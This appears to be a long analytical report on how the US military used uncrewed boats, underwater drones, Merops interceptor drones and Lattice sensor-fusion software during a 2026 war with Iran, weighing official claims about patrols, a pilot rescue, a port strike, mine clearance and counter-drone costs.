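The US Navy used small uncrewed boats in the Iran war to patrol, to rescue two helicopter pilots and to attack a naval base. It also used uncrewed underwater vehicles to survey the seabed and search for mines, and Iran got hold of one of the vehicles. All these craft can do part of their work without an operator, but the military has said very little about how much they did without one.

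### Steering a boat with nobody on board

An uncrewed boat first has to hold a course. An autopilot compares the boat's position and heading with the planned route and corrects for wind and current. Autopilots don't need AI, and yachts have had them for decades.

Avoiding collisions is harder. Radar picks up another vessel, and software estimates its speed and direction to work out whether the two will pass too close. The boat then has to turn in a way the other captain expects. International rules, for example, require a motor vessel to give way to another crossing from its right. Small fishing boats can be difficult to pick out on radar, especially among waves.

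Most large ships broadcast their identity by radio, which makes them easy to recognise. Smugglers and naval speedboats often don't, so an uncrewed boat may need computer vision to tell a speedboat from a tug. But Iranian forces reportedly laid mines from small boats, and a camera can't easily distinguish those crews from people fishing, even when the software identifies the type of boat correctly.

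The operator sits on shore or on another ship. With remote control, the operator steers by watching video from the boat's cameras. With more autonomy, the operator sets a route or patrol area, watches a map and takes over when the software has trouble. Ukraine's explosive boats, which drove much of Russia's Black Sea Fleet out of Crimea, are mainly remote-controlled and cost close to $250,000 each, Reuters reported in August 2025. The United States wants boats that can move in swarms without human command and cost up to a few million dollars each.

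The Navy set up Task Force 59 in Bahrain in September 2021 to bring uncrewed craft and AI into everyday operations in the Middle East. The task force uses AI software to look for patterns of behaviour in what its boats' sensors detect, and the results go to commanders and crewed ships, according to ABC News' *Unmanned drone boat rescues 2 US crew members after helicopter downed* (2026). This could help staff notice a ship that is probably smuggling, even if a person is steering the uncrewed boat.

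Admiral Cooper, who now runs the Iran campaign, oversaw the task force in its early years as commander of the Fifth Fleet. In October 2022 he told reporters that the fleet could put uncrewed craft to sea "for pennies on the dollar" and use its crewed ships more efficiently. His command's statements about the boats therefore come from people with a stake in the idea.

### GARC patrols

The first uncrewed boat that the military confirmed using in the war was the Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft (GARC), a speedboat about five metres long built by the Maryland company BlackSea Technologies. In late March, CENTCOM's spokesman, Captain Hawkins, said that the GARC had logged "over 450 underway hours" and more than 2,200 nautical miles on patrols supporting Operation Epic Fury, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post.

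Those figures give an average speed of about 4.9 knots, or 5.6 miles per hour. The GARC is designed for high-speed operation, so the boats probably spent most of their time drifting or cruising slowly while their sensors monitored the water, which saves fuel and suits surveillance. The average could also include short sprints, since a boat that drifts for five hours and then runs at 30 knots for one hour averages five knots.

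The war was nearly a month old, so 450 hours of patrols averages about 16 or 17 hours a day. If Hawkins was counting every GARC in the region, the boats had together spent less time at sea than one crewed ship on continuous patrol would have. BlackSea had delivered more than 100 GARCs by the previous August, but Hawkins did not say how many were in the Middle East.

He also didn't say who or what steered the boats. The GARC can run autonomously or by remote control, according to The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025). The most useful figure would be how often an operator had to take over, but the Navy hasn't published it for these patrols. Companies testing driverless cars in California have long had to report this figure. Hawkins said the boats improved awareness of "what's happening in regional waters" but gave no example of anything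 they had found.

The GARC's record in tests was poor. In June 2025, a support boat was towing one when someone accidentally sent a command that turned on its engine, according to The Maritime Executive. The GARC surged forward and capsized the support boat, throwing its captain into the water. He was unhurt.

The following month, the Navy was testing several uncrewed boats off California when one stalled. While officials tried to fix a software fault, a GARC hit the stalled boat at speed, rode over its deck and landed back in the water. The Maritime Executive judged from the video that the stalled boat was a Corsair, the model that later carried out the rescue and the attack in the Iran war.

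A source with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents combined software failures with human error. The problems included faulty communication between the boats' own systems and autonomy software from outside companies. This suggests that the software could have worked on its own but failed when connected to another company's boat. After the collision, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied some of the control software.

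The problems continued into the war. A source told Reuters in March that another test in the Middle East had failed in recent weeks and left a GARC inoperable. Hawkins declined to discuss the failures and called the boat "an emerging capability". His patrol figures show that GARCs could stay at sea and cover distance in a war zone, but they don't include breakdowns, so it is impossible to say how reliable the boats were.

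### The rescue of the Apache crew

On 8 June, during the ceasefire, an Army Apache attack helicopter with two pilots aboard went down off Oman. President Trump said the military had told him that Iran was to blame, while CENTCOM said it was still investigating. A Corsair found the pilots, who climbed aboard. "The drone picked them up and transported them to another location on the water," Hawkins said, and a helicopter hoisted them from there. Both were in stable condition.

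Saronic, a Texas company, makes the Corsair, a 24-foot (7.3-metre) diesel boat. Task Force 59 had started using Corsairs in the region only in late March, according to a statement from Hawkins quoted in *US soldiers rescued by drone after Apache helicopter goes down* (Sampson, 2026). The task force and the Army's 82nd Airborne Division led the rescue with help from the Air Force.

Sampson put the rescue at 7:33 p.m. Eastern time, but ABC News gave that as the time of the crash. It was then 3:33 a.m. in Oman, so ABC's version fits better with MarineLink's *US Navy Drone Rescues Apache Helicopter Crew* (2026), which put the crash at around 3 a.m. local time. CENTCOM said only that the rescue took about two hours.

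Hawkins said the Navy picked the Corsair because it was nearby and could do the job. The boat's top speed is 35 knots, so it must have been within about 70 nautical miles to arrive in two hours. Having boats already spread out over the water therefore mattered at least as much as anything their software could do.

The US military has not disclosed how the Corsair located the crew. Its cameras may have spotted them, but a person's head is hard to see from a low boat at night. Military aircrew generally carry emergency radios or beacons, so someone could have sent the boat to a known position. The last few metres need great care, because an error in timing a wave can send the boat over the people in the water. An operator could have steered during the approach using the cameras, and someone was probably at least watching, but CENTCOM has not said whether anyone steered.

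DefenseScoop (2026) called the rescue the first publicised case in which the US military had used an autonomous boat to find and retrieve downed aircrew in a real war. Stars and Stripes (2026) described it as a milestone after five years of experiments. It is the clearest success in the war for any uncrewed American boat, because it is easy to verify that two people were rescued from the sea.

It's less clear what would have happened without the boat. A helicopter still had to come for the pilots, and it might have been able to lift them straight from the water. But the Corsair may have got them out of the sea sooner, and may have moved them away from a place where Iran, if Trump was right, had just shot down an aircraft. By mid-May, US forces had already destroyed two of their own aircraft during rescue missions in the war.

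### The attack on Bandar Abbas

Five weeks later, the Navy used the same type of boat as a weapon. On 12 July, as US strikes on Iran resumed, three Corsairs loaded with explosives hit the port at Bandar Abbas, Iran's main naval base on the Strait of Hormuz. Their target was a maintenance facility for submarines and ships, according to CENTCOM's *U.S. Sea Drones Strike Submarine and Ship Maintenance Facility in Iran* (2026).

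A Corsair can carry 1,000 pounds and travel more than 1,000 nautical miles. CENTCOM didn't reveal where it launched the three boats or how much explosive they carried. Bandar Abbas is roughly 50 nautical miles from the nearest part of Oman, a trip of about an hour and a half at top speed.

The only damage claim is CENTCOM's statement that the strikes "degraded Iran's ability to continue attacking commercial shipping", and CENTCOM did not list any destroyed buildings or vessels. gCaptain (2026) reported that the same wave of strikes involved fighter aircraft, warships and one-way attack drones, probably LUCAS, and hit air defences, radar sites and small boats. Those weapons could instead have caused any later fall in Iranian attacks.

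The public evidence is a 25-second video that CENTCOM released. D'Urso (2026), in *U.S. Employs Armed Surface Drones In Combat For The First Time*, described footage from an aerial drone and from a camera on one of the Corsairs as it approached a pier. The boats explode on impact, and an image from the video shows smoke rising. The video is good evidence that the boats reached the port and exploded there, but it doesn't show the condition of the maintenance facility afterwards. Press coverage of the attack relied on CENTCOM's statement and footage. Satellite photographs from before and after the attack would be better evidence of any damage.

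The boat that filmed the video destroyed itself, so its pictures must have reached US forces by radio before the explosion. An operator could therefore have watched the final approach and perhaps steered the boat. D'Urso wrote that the boats approached the base "independently", but this may only mean that each took its own path. gCaptain noted that a Corsair can operate autonomously or under remote supervision, and CENTCOM has not disclosed which mode it used.

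Reaching the pier did not require much AI, because a pier doesn't move and a boat could follow preset coordinates to it, as a Shahed drone does. Autonomy would have been more useful for avoiding other vessels on the way or for continuing if Iran jammed the radio link. Saronic advertises an "embedded AI stack" that can take new sensors and autonomy software, according to Defense News, but that general description doesn't show which functions were switched on that night.

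A Corsair costs about $1.2 million, according to an estimate from the market research firm Sacra that ABC News cited. Three would cost $3.6 million, less than the price of two Tomahawks, and could carry up to 3,000 pounds in total, compared with about 2,000 pounds for the two missiles' warheads. But a Tomahawk can hit a particular workshop inland, while a boat can only hit something at the water's edge, where much of its blast may go into the sea or against a harbour wall.

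The Navy could afford to lose a few boats. In December 2025 it confirmed a $392 million production deal with Saronic, according to The War Zone's *This Is The Corsair Drone Boat That Plucked The Downed Apache Crew*. At the price Sacra gives, that would buy about 325 boats if all the money were spent on them.

### Why March and July were both called a "first"

In March, Reuters wrote that Washington had confirmed using uncrewed boats in an active conflict for the first time. In July, CENTCOM said that American forces had used sea drones "in combat operations" for the first time. The two claims are compatible because the Corsairs in July were used as weapons, while the GARCs in March were patrolling, and Reuters reported at the time that there was no sign they had been used in attacks.

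CENTCOM's phrase is still confusing, because it had described the March patrols as support for a combat operation. D'Urso's wording, the first confirmed combat use of armed uncrewed boats, is more exact. Nobody has shown that the Corsairs were acting autonomously, so gCaptain's report that the military had used autonomous maritime systems in combat for the first time goes beyond the evidence.

These were firsts only for the United States. Ukraine had been attacking Russian ships with explosive boats for years, and Iran had hit oil tankers in the Gulf with sea drones at least twice in the first month of the war.

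### How Iran got a Dive-LD

On 8 September, the navy of Iran's Revolutionary Guards said it had "trapped" one of America's most modern and intelligent uncrewed submarines at the entrance to the Strait of Hormuz. Iranian state media identified it as a Dive-LD, made by the California company Anduril. In *Underwater Drone Captured By Iran Matches American Anduril Model* (Sutton, 2026), independent analyst H I Sutton compared Iran's images with the American design and found a close match.

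The Pentagon did not dispute losing an underwater drone, but it gave a different account of the loss. Hawkins said the vehicle had been "essentially dead in the water for more than a day" (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. military's Anduril Dive-LD drone was 'dead in the water'*). It malfunctioned while surveying the area "in support of ongoing operations". He did not explain what had gone wrong or why US forces had not recovered it in that time.

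Both accounts may be largely true. The vehicle could have broken down on Sunday or early Monday, and the Guards could have found it drifting and towed it away on Tuesday. Only the word "trapped" would then be misleading, since it suggests that Iran stopped a working submarine. Ali and Brock (2026) report in *Iran says it captured US submarine drone in Strait of Hormuz* that Reuters could not verify Iran's version and that the Pentagon's statement didn't address it.

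An underwater vehicle needs more autonomy than a boat. Radio and GPS signals barely penetrate seawater, so nobody can steer it by live video. It has to estimate its own position from its speed and turns and decide what to do when something blocks its path. Sound can carry short messages, but much more slowly than radio. An operator often has to wait for the vehicle to surface to check its condition, and a fault can go unnoticed for hours.

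The Dive-LD is 19 feet long, weighs about three tons and can work for up to ten days at a time. Anduril says it can dive to 6,000 metres, though most of the strait is less than 100 metres deep. It cost about $2.5 million in 2024. Its jobs include mapping the seabed, inspecting cables and hunting for mines.

Hawkins told Vincent that the lost vehicle was an older version that carried no secret sonar or radar and had gathered nothing sensitive. According to Dunya News' *Iran says it captured US submarine drone in Strait of Hormuz* (2026), Anduril also said it posed no security threat. If so, Iran would mainly have gained a close look at a commercial product, including its hull, batteries, motor and navigation sensors. Engineers could learn from those parts, as American engineers learned from the Shahed when they copied it.

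The stored data could be more useful to Iran than the hardware. A survey vehicle normally records where it has been and what its sonar picked up. Even if no single image was secret, Iran could learn from the route which parts of the strait US forces were checking and how often. If the vehicle also carried software for recognising mines, Iran could in principle test its own mines against it and look for shapes that the software misses. People outside the military do not know whether any of this was on board or whether encryption would stop Iran from reading it.

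### Hunting for mines in the Strait of Hormuz

US forces used uncrewed vehicles to search for mines in the strait. AI probably helped identify what they found, but no official has confirmed this.

CENTCOM announced on 11 April that underwater drones would join the clearance effort within days, but didn't identify them. DefenseScoop's *Navy to use underwater drones to help clear Iranian mines* (2026) suggested they might be the Knifefish, which General Dynamics built to search a minefield while its mother ship stays outside. However, the Knifefish normally works from Littoral Combat Ships, and CENTCOM's list of equipment in the war did not include any at the time.

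In early May, Cooper said his forces had used "exquisite technology" to open a mine-free lane, according to DefenseScoop's *U.S. deploying ‘umbrella’ of defense and tech assets to shield ships*. On 27 August he announced that they had cleared the established shipping lanes. In the remarks quoted in *U.S. Military Says It Has Cleared Iran’s Mines From Strait of Hormuz* (Schuler, 2026), he credited Navy divers, SEALs and air power, and didn't mention drones or AI.

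*How US used Navy divers, underwater drones to clear Strait of Hormuz* (Stephen N R, 2026) summarises the fullest account, which people familiar with the mission gave to the Financial Times. In their account, uncrewed boats and underwater vehicles scanned the seabed with high-resolution sonar, mostly at night. When they found a suspicious object, divers went out in an inflatable boat, attached an explosive charge to it and blew it up. Robotic underwater craft could also destroy mines. The work took four months, and no American casualties have been reported.

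AI would be used between the sonar scan and the dive. Side-scan sonar sends out pulses to both sides of a vehicle and builds a picture of the seabed from the echoes. A mine shows up as a bright spot with a dark shadow behind it, but a boulder or an oil drum can look the same. A computer vision model trained on thousands of labelled sonar images can mark the objects that look most like mines, so that an analyst doesn't have to study every metre of seabed. An inspection by camera or diver then identifies each object.

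The Navy runs a programme called Project AMMO, short for Accelerated Machine Learning for Maritime Operations. In late April it awarded Domino Data Lab, a San Francisco company, a contract worth up to $99.7 million to expand its work on the project, according to *US Navy turns to AI firm Domino for options* (Stone, 2026). The Navy uses Domino's system to train its detection models, check how well they work at sea and send out corrections.

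Retraining matters because a model that has learned to find Russian mines in the Baltic may miss an Iranian mine of a different shape on a different seabed. Updating a model used to take up to six months, according to Stone, and Domino says it has cut that to days. Its chief operating officer, Thomas Robinson, said that vehicles trained for the Baltic could be ready for Hormuz "in a week rather than a year", though a year is twice Stone's maximum for the old process. The Navy had no immediate comment.

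The contract shows that underwater vehicles with AI detection existed and that the Navy wanted to improve them quickly, but it doesn't show that Domino's software was used in the strait. The new money could have given only limited help at first, because Cooper was describing a finished lane less than two weeks after the award. Earlier versions of the Navy's models could have been in use by then.

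It is also hard to judge how well the search worked, because nobody outside Iran, and perhaps nobody inside it, knows how many mines there were. The International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, said in June that there were about 80 mines in key shipping lanes. But analysts who studied satellite images found no clear sign of some of the minelaying that Iran claimed, and the Financial Times cited only one confirmed sighting, by a Pakistani survey ship in May. Cooper did not say how many mines his forces had found.

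If there were 80 mines, a search that found 95 percent of them would still leave four in the shipping lanes. War-risk insurance for a typical supertanker had risen to as much as $10 million, so shipowners needed to be confident that the lanes were clear. A missed mine does far more harm than a false alarm, which wastes a dive, so the Navy would want software that flags too many objects rather than too few. Divers would then have more objects to check, which might help explain why the work took months.

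*UDT 2026* (Dee, 2026) reported that in April Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, presented wargames suggesting that uncrewed systems could clear the strait within weeks if nobody interfered with them. The actual search took much longer, but conditions were far from peaceful, so the delay doesn't show that the vehicles performed badly.

The lanes also needed checking again. On the day of Cooper's August announcement, the Joint Maritime Information Center, which advises merchant ships, still warned of drifting and uncharted mines and said that surveys were continuing. Three days later, US forces struck launchers on Larak Island that they said were about to fire more mines into the strait. The Dive-LD may have been on one of these surveys when it broke down the next week, but Hawkins described its task only in general terms.

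By late October, CENTCOM reported that the lanes remained clear and it had helped more than 3,000 ships through, according to Israel National News' *CENTCOM chief declares* (2026). The Navy has also ordered more Lionfish, a small underwater drone, because it needs more capacity for mine detection and reconnaissance, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Navy orders more underwater drones as Iran attacks on Hormuz intensify*. The order suggests that the Navy considers such vehicles useful, but it has published no figures on how many mines the vehicles found or missed.

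## Interceptor drones and air defence software

US forces also used drones to defend themselves against Iran's drones. The best-known system is Merops, which launches small propeller-driven interceptors at Shahed drones and uses AI to guide them in the last part of their flight. The Army bought 13,000 of these interceptors in the first days of the war. Merops has destroyed thousands of Russian drones in Ukraine, but the only kills the press has reported for US forces in the Middle East are "at least one" Shahed in July.

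### Why Shaheds are expensive to stop

The Shahed-136, which the United States copied to make LUCAS, is slow and cannot defend itself, but it is hard to find and the weapons that destroy it are expensive. Radars set up to spot fast missiles have trouble detecting drones, which can look like birds or planes, according to *The U.S. is sending an AI-powered anti-drone system to the Mideast* (Burrows, 2026). In the first week of the war, Pentagon officials privately told members of Congress that they were struggling to stop the waves of drones. Another US official called the response "disappointing", because Iran was firing a much more basic version than the one Russia keeps improving.

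C4ISRNET's *Video shows a Ukrainian unit running down a Russian Shahed* (2026) reported that the Pentagon used hundreds of Patriot missiles, which cost more than $3 million each, against Shaheds. A Shahed costs $30,000 to $50,000 by the US Army's estimate. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, described the cost as a "math problem". Every Patriot fired at a drone also leaves one fewer for ballistic missiles, which a small interceptor drone can't stop.

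On 1 March, the second day of the war, a jet-powered Shahed hit an American outpost at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait, killing six soldiers and wounding dozens. Army investigators found that the drone had evaded the defences, an official told the Associated Press (*Iranian drone that killed 6 soldiers in Kuwait evaded US defenses*, ABC News, 2026). According to *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (Arab News, 2026), radar did not detect the drone, and the Army concluded that it had made every effort to prevent casualties. Officers who served there dispute this, saying that two generals went ahead with the plan to use the port although they knew it lacked defences against drones.

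*A Decade-Long Struggle to Thwart Iran's Drones Carries Warnings for the UK*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, traces US efforts to counter Iranian drones back to 2018. The Army fielded the Coyote interceptor, at about $100,000 each, and sent truck-mounted lasers to Iraq, where they reportedly proved unreliable in the dust. When the Iran war began, the Army still had too few of these weapons to protect every site.

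### A Merops engagement from radar to impact

A Merops system consists of a ground control station, a launcher and interceptors called Surveyors. Perennial Autonomy, a company backed by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, makes all three. The system fits on a pickup truck, and a crew of four can set it up and reload it within minutes, according to *NATO allies demonstrate counter-UAS capability during live-fire demonstration in Poland* (Watkins, 2025). The manufacturer discloses few details, so most public information comes from exercises in Poland and from Ukrainian crews.

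A Merops engagement starts with radar. The system can use several types, and the Army added more for the Middle East, which an official called "particularly helpful when there are multiple projectiles in the air" (Rozouvan, *US deployed more than 20 Merops C-UASs in CENTCOM for Iran operations*). A Ukrainian soldier training on Merops told LB.ua that programs that predict a target's path can be wrong by a kilometre (*Drone itself is just ammunition*, 2026). He trusted the radar more, if it was well calibrated and had a good operator.

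The crew then launches a Surveyor from the truck with compressed air, and the pilot can fly it towards the target with an Xbox controller. Working out the best course is the biggest challenge for new pilots, according to Business Insider's *Western soldiers are turning to Xbox controllers* (2025). A Surveyor flies at up to 174 miles per hour (280 km/h), and a Shahed-136 cruises at about 115. If the crew launches one minute after a Shahed passes overhead, the interceptor needs about two more minutes to catch it. After a five-minute delay, the chase takes almost ten minutes and covers 28 miles. Launching early and meeting the drone on its way in is therefore much better.

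A jet-powered Shahed, the type that hit Port Shuaiba, can exceed 186 miles per hour, so a Surveyor can't overtake one flying at full speed. It has to approach from ahead or wait for the target to slow down. Ukrainian crews have found that these drones slow down when they turn, and ordinary interceptors sometimes destroy them.

As the Surveyor gets close to its target, it can use its own sensors to home in on heat, radio signals or radar reflections, according to Charter97 (2025). If it uses a heat-sensing camera, tracking software generally finds the target in each frame, predicts its position a moment later and steers the interceptor to meet it. The pilot no longer has to make tiny corrections over a radio link that may be slow or jammed.

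The distance at which Merops takes over is not public. The Ukrainian soldiers said that with their previous interceptor, the pilot had to find the target on a screen from about 200 metres away, using a poorer camera. At the speeds given above, a Surveyor covers that distance in about eight seconds when approaching from behind, and in less than two when approaching head-on. The soldiers said Merops locks on from farther away, and one said his impression during training was that it makes the job "50% easier".

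The Surveyor destroys its target by hitting it or by exploding nearby. Its warhead weighs 4.4 pounds, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Pentagon Deploys Merops Drone Interceptor System to Counter Iranian Shahed Threat*. Crews recover the drones by parachute in training, but combat flights are one-way, and a self-destruct function keeps the enemy from recovering the drone's parts.

### Where a person decides

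The main human decision comes before launch, when someone must judge whether the object on the radar is hostile and worth an interceptor. In Ukraine the crew commander decides how to use the limited supply. Crews don't use a $15,000 Surveyor against a Molniya, a small Russian attack drone, because a Molniya costs at most $1,600. They use a cheaper drone instead.

It is less clear whether the pilot must confirm the target once the Surveyor has locked on, or can only call off the attack. *Next-generation interceptors*, by Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, describes a different system in which the operator picks a target and orders the drone to engage, and the drone then finds, tracks and attacks it by itself. Merops may work similarly.

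Burrows wrote that Merops uses AI to navigate when satellite and electronic communications are jammed. If the link to the pilot is down, nobody can call the interceptor back, so the decision to launch is the last one a human makes. This makes it critical to identify the target before launch in the crowded skies over Kuwait, where a Kuwaiti fighter shot down three American F-15Es by mistake. Having no human control after launch would be acceptable if the only object nearby were an uncrewed Shahed.

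### How many went to the Middle East

The published figures look inconsistent mainly because they count different things at different times.

| Figure | What it counts | Approximate date |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Interceptors dispatched to the Middle East | By 5 March |
| 13,000 | Interceptors the Army bought | By 8 March |
| More than 20 | Complete systems sent to protect forces in CENTCOM's area | Operational by 14 March |

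Army Secretary Dan Driscoll told Bloomberg that the Army had dispatched 10,000 interceptors within five days of the start of the war, Unmanned Airspace reported. In April he told Congress that the Army had bought 13,000 "within about eight days". The 10,000 were probably part of the larger purchase, which would leave 3,000 for later delivery or use elsewhere. Neither figure measures how many interceptors the troops fired.

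The dates are harder to reconcile. On 6 March, a day after Driscoll's five days had run out, officials told the Associated Press that Merops would "soon be sent". The next day, officials confirmed that the Army was deploying it (Business Insider's *The US is sending a new drone-killer to the Middle East* (2026)). Driscoll may have been counting from when the Army ordered the shipment, or the first crates may have left before the officials spoke. Either explanation is consistent with what an official told Rozouvan, that the systems were operational within two weeks of Iran's first counter-strikes, because delivered interceptors cannot be used without control stations, radars and trained crews, and the training course in Poland took two weeks.

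A manager at Dignitas, the Ukrainian charity that trains Merops crews, compared the control station to a gun and the interceptors to its ammunition. The Army sent many interceptors for very few stations. If 10,000 interceptors were shared equally among 20 stations, each would have 500. The manager said a Ukrainian crew needs at least 32 a month. At that rate, 500 would last more than 15 months, though a busy site would use them much faster.

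Some of the interceptors may have gone to other countries. Burrows reported that Merops would also go to places with no US forces, and the official's count of 20 included only systems that protected US forces. The Army described Merops as defending "U.S. forces and regional partners" in *G‑TEAD Delivers Rapid Counter‑Drone Capability to NATO’s Eastern Flank* (Hepburn, 2026). A shortage of stations and crews could also have limited use of the interceptors.

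### Results in the Middle East

The clearest report of a success concerns Kuwait in the week before 25 July, when fighting had resumed. US forces there used Merops to destroy a Shahed, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine-tested U.S. drone downs Iranian Shahed over Kuwait*, which summarises a Business Insider story. A fuller summary in Ukrainian, InternetUA's *США збили "Шахед" дроном-перехоплювачем, який протестували в Україні* (2026), reports that US forces destroyed "at least one" Shahed and that this was the first time American troops had used Merops in combat.

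If that is right, Merops had been in the region for four months without an American crew using it to shoot anything down. Driscoll had suggested otherwise in April, when he told Congress that the interceptors "protected U.S. troops" and spoke in the present tense of taking Shaheds down. But he did not say how often troops had used the interceptors, how many Shaheds they had destroyed or exactly where they were, as Altman (2026) noted in *Cheap Interceptor Drones Proven In Ukraine Protected U.S. Troops Against Iranian Shaheds*.

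The two accounts can be reconciled in several ways. Driscoll may have been referring to results in Ukraine, or to kills by Gulf countries' crews. He may have counted troops as protected once a Merops system was in place to defend them. In a May press release, the Pentagon described the systems as "currently being employed" in CENTCOM's area, which would also fit a system that was ready to fire but had not fired. The July report may instead describe the first kill that officials were willing to confirm. The manufacturer declined to discuss its equipment's performance in the Middle East, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon awards $500 million contract to Perennial Autonomy for counter-drone systems*.

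A low number of kills would not necessarily mean that Merops worked badly. Iranian drone attacks had already fallen steeply by 10 March, and the systems may not have been ready until several days later. They came too late for the heaviest attacks, including the one on Port Shuaiba. A Merops crew at the port would still have had little chance against a jet that the radar never detected.

Merops was not the main defence in July. According to InternetUA's summary, US forces had intercepted dozens of Iranian missiles and drones since the fighting resumed. Others got through, and at least four American service members died that month. Calculating a success rate for Merops would require the Army to publish how many interceptors its crews launched at Iranian drones and how many hit.

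### Results in Ukraine

Merops has a much longer record in Ukraine, which has used it since 2024. In November 2025, American officials credited it with shooting down more than 1,000 Shaheds. By May 2026, the manufacturer was claiming more than 4,000 Russian drones shot down. The higher number covers a longer period and may include reconnaissance drones, which Ukrainian crews also use Merops against.

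Brigadier General Curtis King, who commands the US Army's air defences in Europe, said in November 2025 that Merops accounted for 40 percent of all the Shaheds destroyed in Ukraine. If Merops had destroyed about 1,000 by then, Ukraine's total would have been only 2,500. But Russia was launching thousands every month at the time, and Ukraine was stopping most of them. King's percentage may be accurate for a particular area, or for Shaheds destroyed by interceptor drones, but it can't be right for the whole war.

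A third claim depends on an unusually high price for the Shahed. Major Nicholas Chopp, an Army spokesman in Europe, said that $15 million worth of interceptors had destroyed $200 million worth of Shaheds (Rozouvan, *Project Eagle's Merops C-UAS used in Ukraine for over 18 months*). At $15,000 each, $15 million buys 1,000 interceptors. Even if every one destroyed a Shahed, each Shahed would have to cost $200,000, at least four times Driscoll's estimate.

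The best figures on accuracy are for a single shift, in which one Ukrainian crew destroyed 32 targets with 34 Surveyors, a hit rate of 94 percent. This was the best Merops result of the year, so the average must be lower. C4ISRNET also described footage from June of Merops interceptors failing to stop a Russian drone, and an April test in Romania that failed because of "target maneuvering". Bad weather also blinds the cameras. One instructor said he had flown interceptors by hand through hail, heavy snow and fog, but those interceptors had no automatic targeting.

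The results in Ukraine also depend on constant updates. When Russia gave its Shaheds the ability to take evasive action in the summer of 2025, the engineers needed two weeks to develop a countermeasure. Iran's drones were simpler, which should have made them easier targets, but American crews had much less practice than the Ukrainians. The Ukrainian hit rate is therefore a reasonable sign of Merops's capability, but a poor estimate of its performance over Kuwait.

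### What it costs to shoot down a Shahed

If each interceptor costs $15,000 and hits with probability p, regardless of earlier attempts, a kill takes 1/p interceptors and costs $15,000/p on average. Driscoll estimated the price of a Shahed at $30,000 to $50,000. The average kill costs less than the high estimate if p is above 0.3, and less than the low estimate if p is above 0.5.

| Chance of a hit (p) | Interceptors per kill | Cost per kill | Comparison |
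|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.1 | $16,700 | Cheaper than any Shahed |
| 0.75 | 1.3 | $20,000 | Cheaper than any Shahed |
| 0.5 | 2 | $30,000 | Equal to the low estimate |
| 0.3 | 3.3 | $50,000 | Equal to the high estimate |
| 0.1 | 10 | $150,000 | Three to five Shaheds |
| 0.005 | 200 | $3 million | One Patriot missile |

Merops therefore has to hit at least half the time to be sure of costing less than its target. It could hit only once in 200 shots and still cost no more per hit than a Patriot, even if every Patriot hit. The Army bought 13,000 Merops interceptors for about $195 million, enough for at most 65 Patriots.

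Merops compares less favourably on cost with weapons cheaper than the Patriot. Fighter jets and Reapers can shoot down drones with APKWS, a laser-guided rocket that costs $25,000 to $40,000 a shot, according to Small Wars Journal's *The MQ-9 Gets Cheaper Teeth* (2026). If the rocket always hit, Merops would need a hit rate between 38 and 60 percent to match its cost per drone shot down. This comparison excludes the cost of flying the aircraft, which is tens of thousands of dollars an hour for an F-15.

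The formula also leaves out the radars, control stations and crews and, more importantly, the Shaheds that get through. If p is 0.5 and the crew has time for only two attempts, the average kill still costs $30,000, but one Shahed in four reaches its target. Armies therefore back up the interceptors with guns, missiles and jammers.

Comparing an interceptor's price with a Shahed's shows whether the defender can afford a long war, but a crew deciding whether to fire should consider what the drone could hit. A drone heading for a barracks or a parked $30 million Reaper is worth stopping even if it takes ten interceptors.

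Driscoll expects the price to fall below $10,000 as production grows. At $10,000 each, interceptors that hit one time in three would cost $30,000 per kill, the same as a Shahed. Ukraine's interceptors cost $1,000 to $3,000, so even the most expensive would need to hit only one time in ten to match that. In August 2025, Kyiv asked the Pentagon to help increase production and offered to build the interceptors jointly, but Washington declined.

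In May the Pentagon signed a three-year contract worth up to $500 million with Perennial Autonomy, covering Merops and two other drones. The Army doesn't own the Merops design, so in June it opened a competition for an interceptor that any manufacturer could build. Merops became a "program of record" in 142 days, according to *Army Explains How Merops Interceptor Drone Became Program Of Record* (Newdick, 2026). That status generally means a regular place in the budget. These decisions show that the Army rates Merops highly, but it may have made them more because of the system's record in Ukraine than because of anything that happened in the Gulf.

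### Lattice

A large base may have radars, cameras, jammers, guns and interceptor drones from different companies. Anduril's Lattice software connects this equipment so that staff can operate it all as a single system.

Software of this kind first has to identify which reports describe the same object. If a radar picks up something eight miles to the north and a camera sees a small aircraft in the same direction, the program checks whether the positions and speeds match. If they do, it combines the reports into a single track on the map. An error at this stage may send two interceptors at one drone that was counted twice, or let a drone through because the program merged it with another.

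The software can then help staff identify the object, see which weapons are within range and send the target's position to the weapon they choose. This saves an operator from reading coordinates off one company's screen and typing them into another's. How much Lattice does without a person depends on how the military sets it up.

The US military gave Lattice a central role in a counter-drone exercise at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona in September 2026. *What's unique about Northcom's Falcon Peak 26.2 counter-drone exercise* (Vincent, 2026) reports that at least 20 participating companies had to feed their sensor data, radar tracks and targeting data into it. An official at the test site said the aim was for any counter-drone equipment to "plug-and-play". The Pentagon's counter-drone task force has also chosen Lattice to coordinate counter-drone defences, under an $87 million contract.

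It is unconfirmed whether US forces used Lattice against Iran, or where, and neither the exercise nor the contract is evidence that they did. The exercise dealt with drones along the Mexican border, and Vincent's account of it doesn't mention the war. The same task force awarded the Merops contract and said its systems could "integrate with existing command and control architectures". Those might include Lattice at bases in the Gulf, but that is a guess based on a general phrase.

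Lattice would also have had little data to work with at Port Shuaiba, because the radar did not detect the drone. Ukraine partly covers gaps in its radar with networks of acoustic sensors that listen for Shaheds, which at first relied on mobile phones. Fusion software is well suited to merging hundreds of faint reports from such a network, but only once the sensors are in place.

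## Human control and military results

People debating AI in the Iran war disagree about whether those who approve strikes properly check what software shows them, and about whether hitting so many targets so quickly brought the United States closer to its aims. Both disputes began with Maven's role in targeting, and they apply much less evenly to the drones, warning tools and transport apps.

### The directive on autonomous weapons

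Directive 3000.09 sets the Pentagon's rules for weapons that can choose their own targets. Ashton Carter, then deputy defense secretary, issued it in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The Department of Defense amended that version, *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), in May 2017 and replaced it on 25 January 2023 with *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which was in force when the bombing of Iran began.

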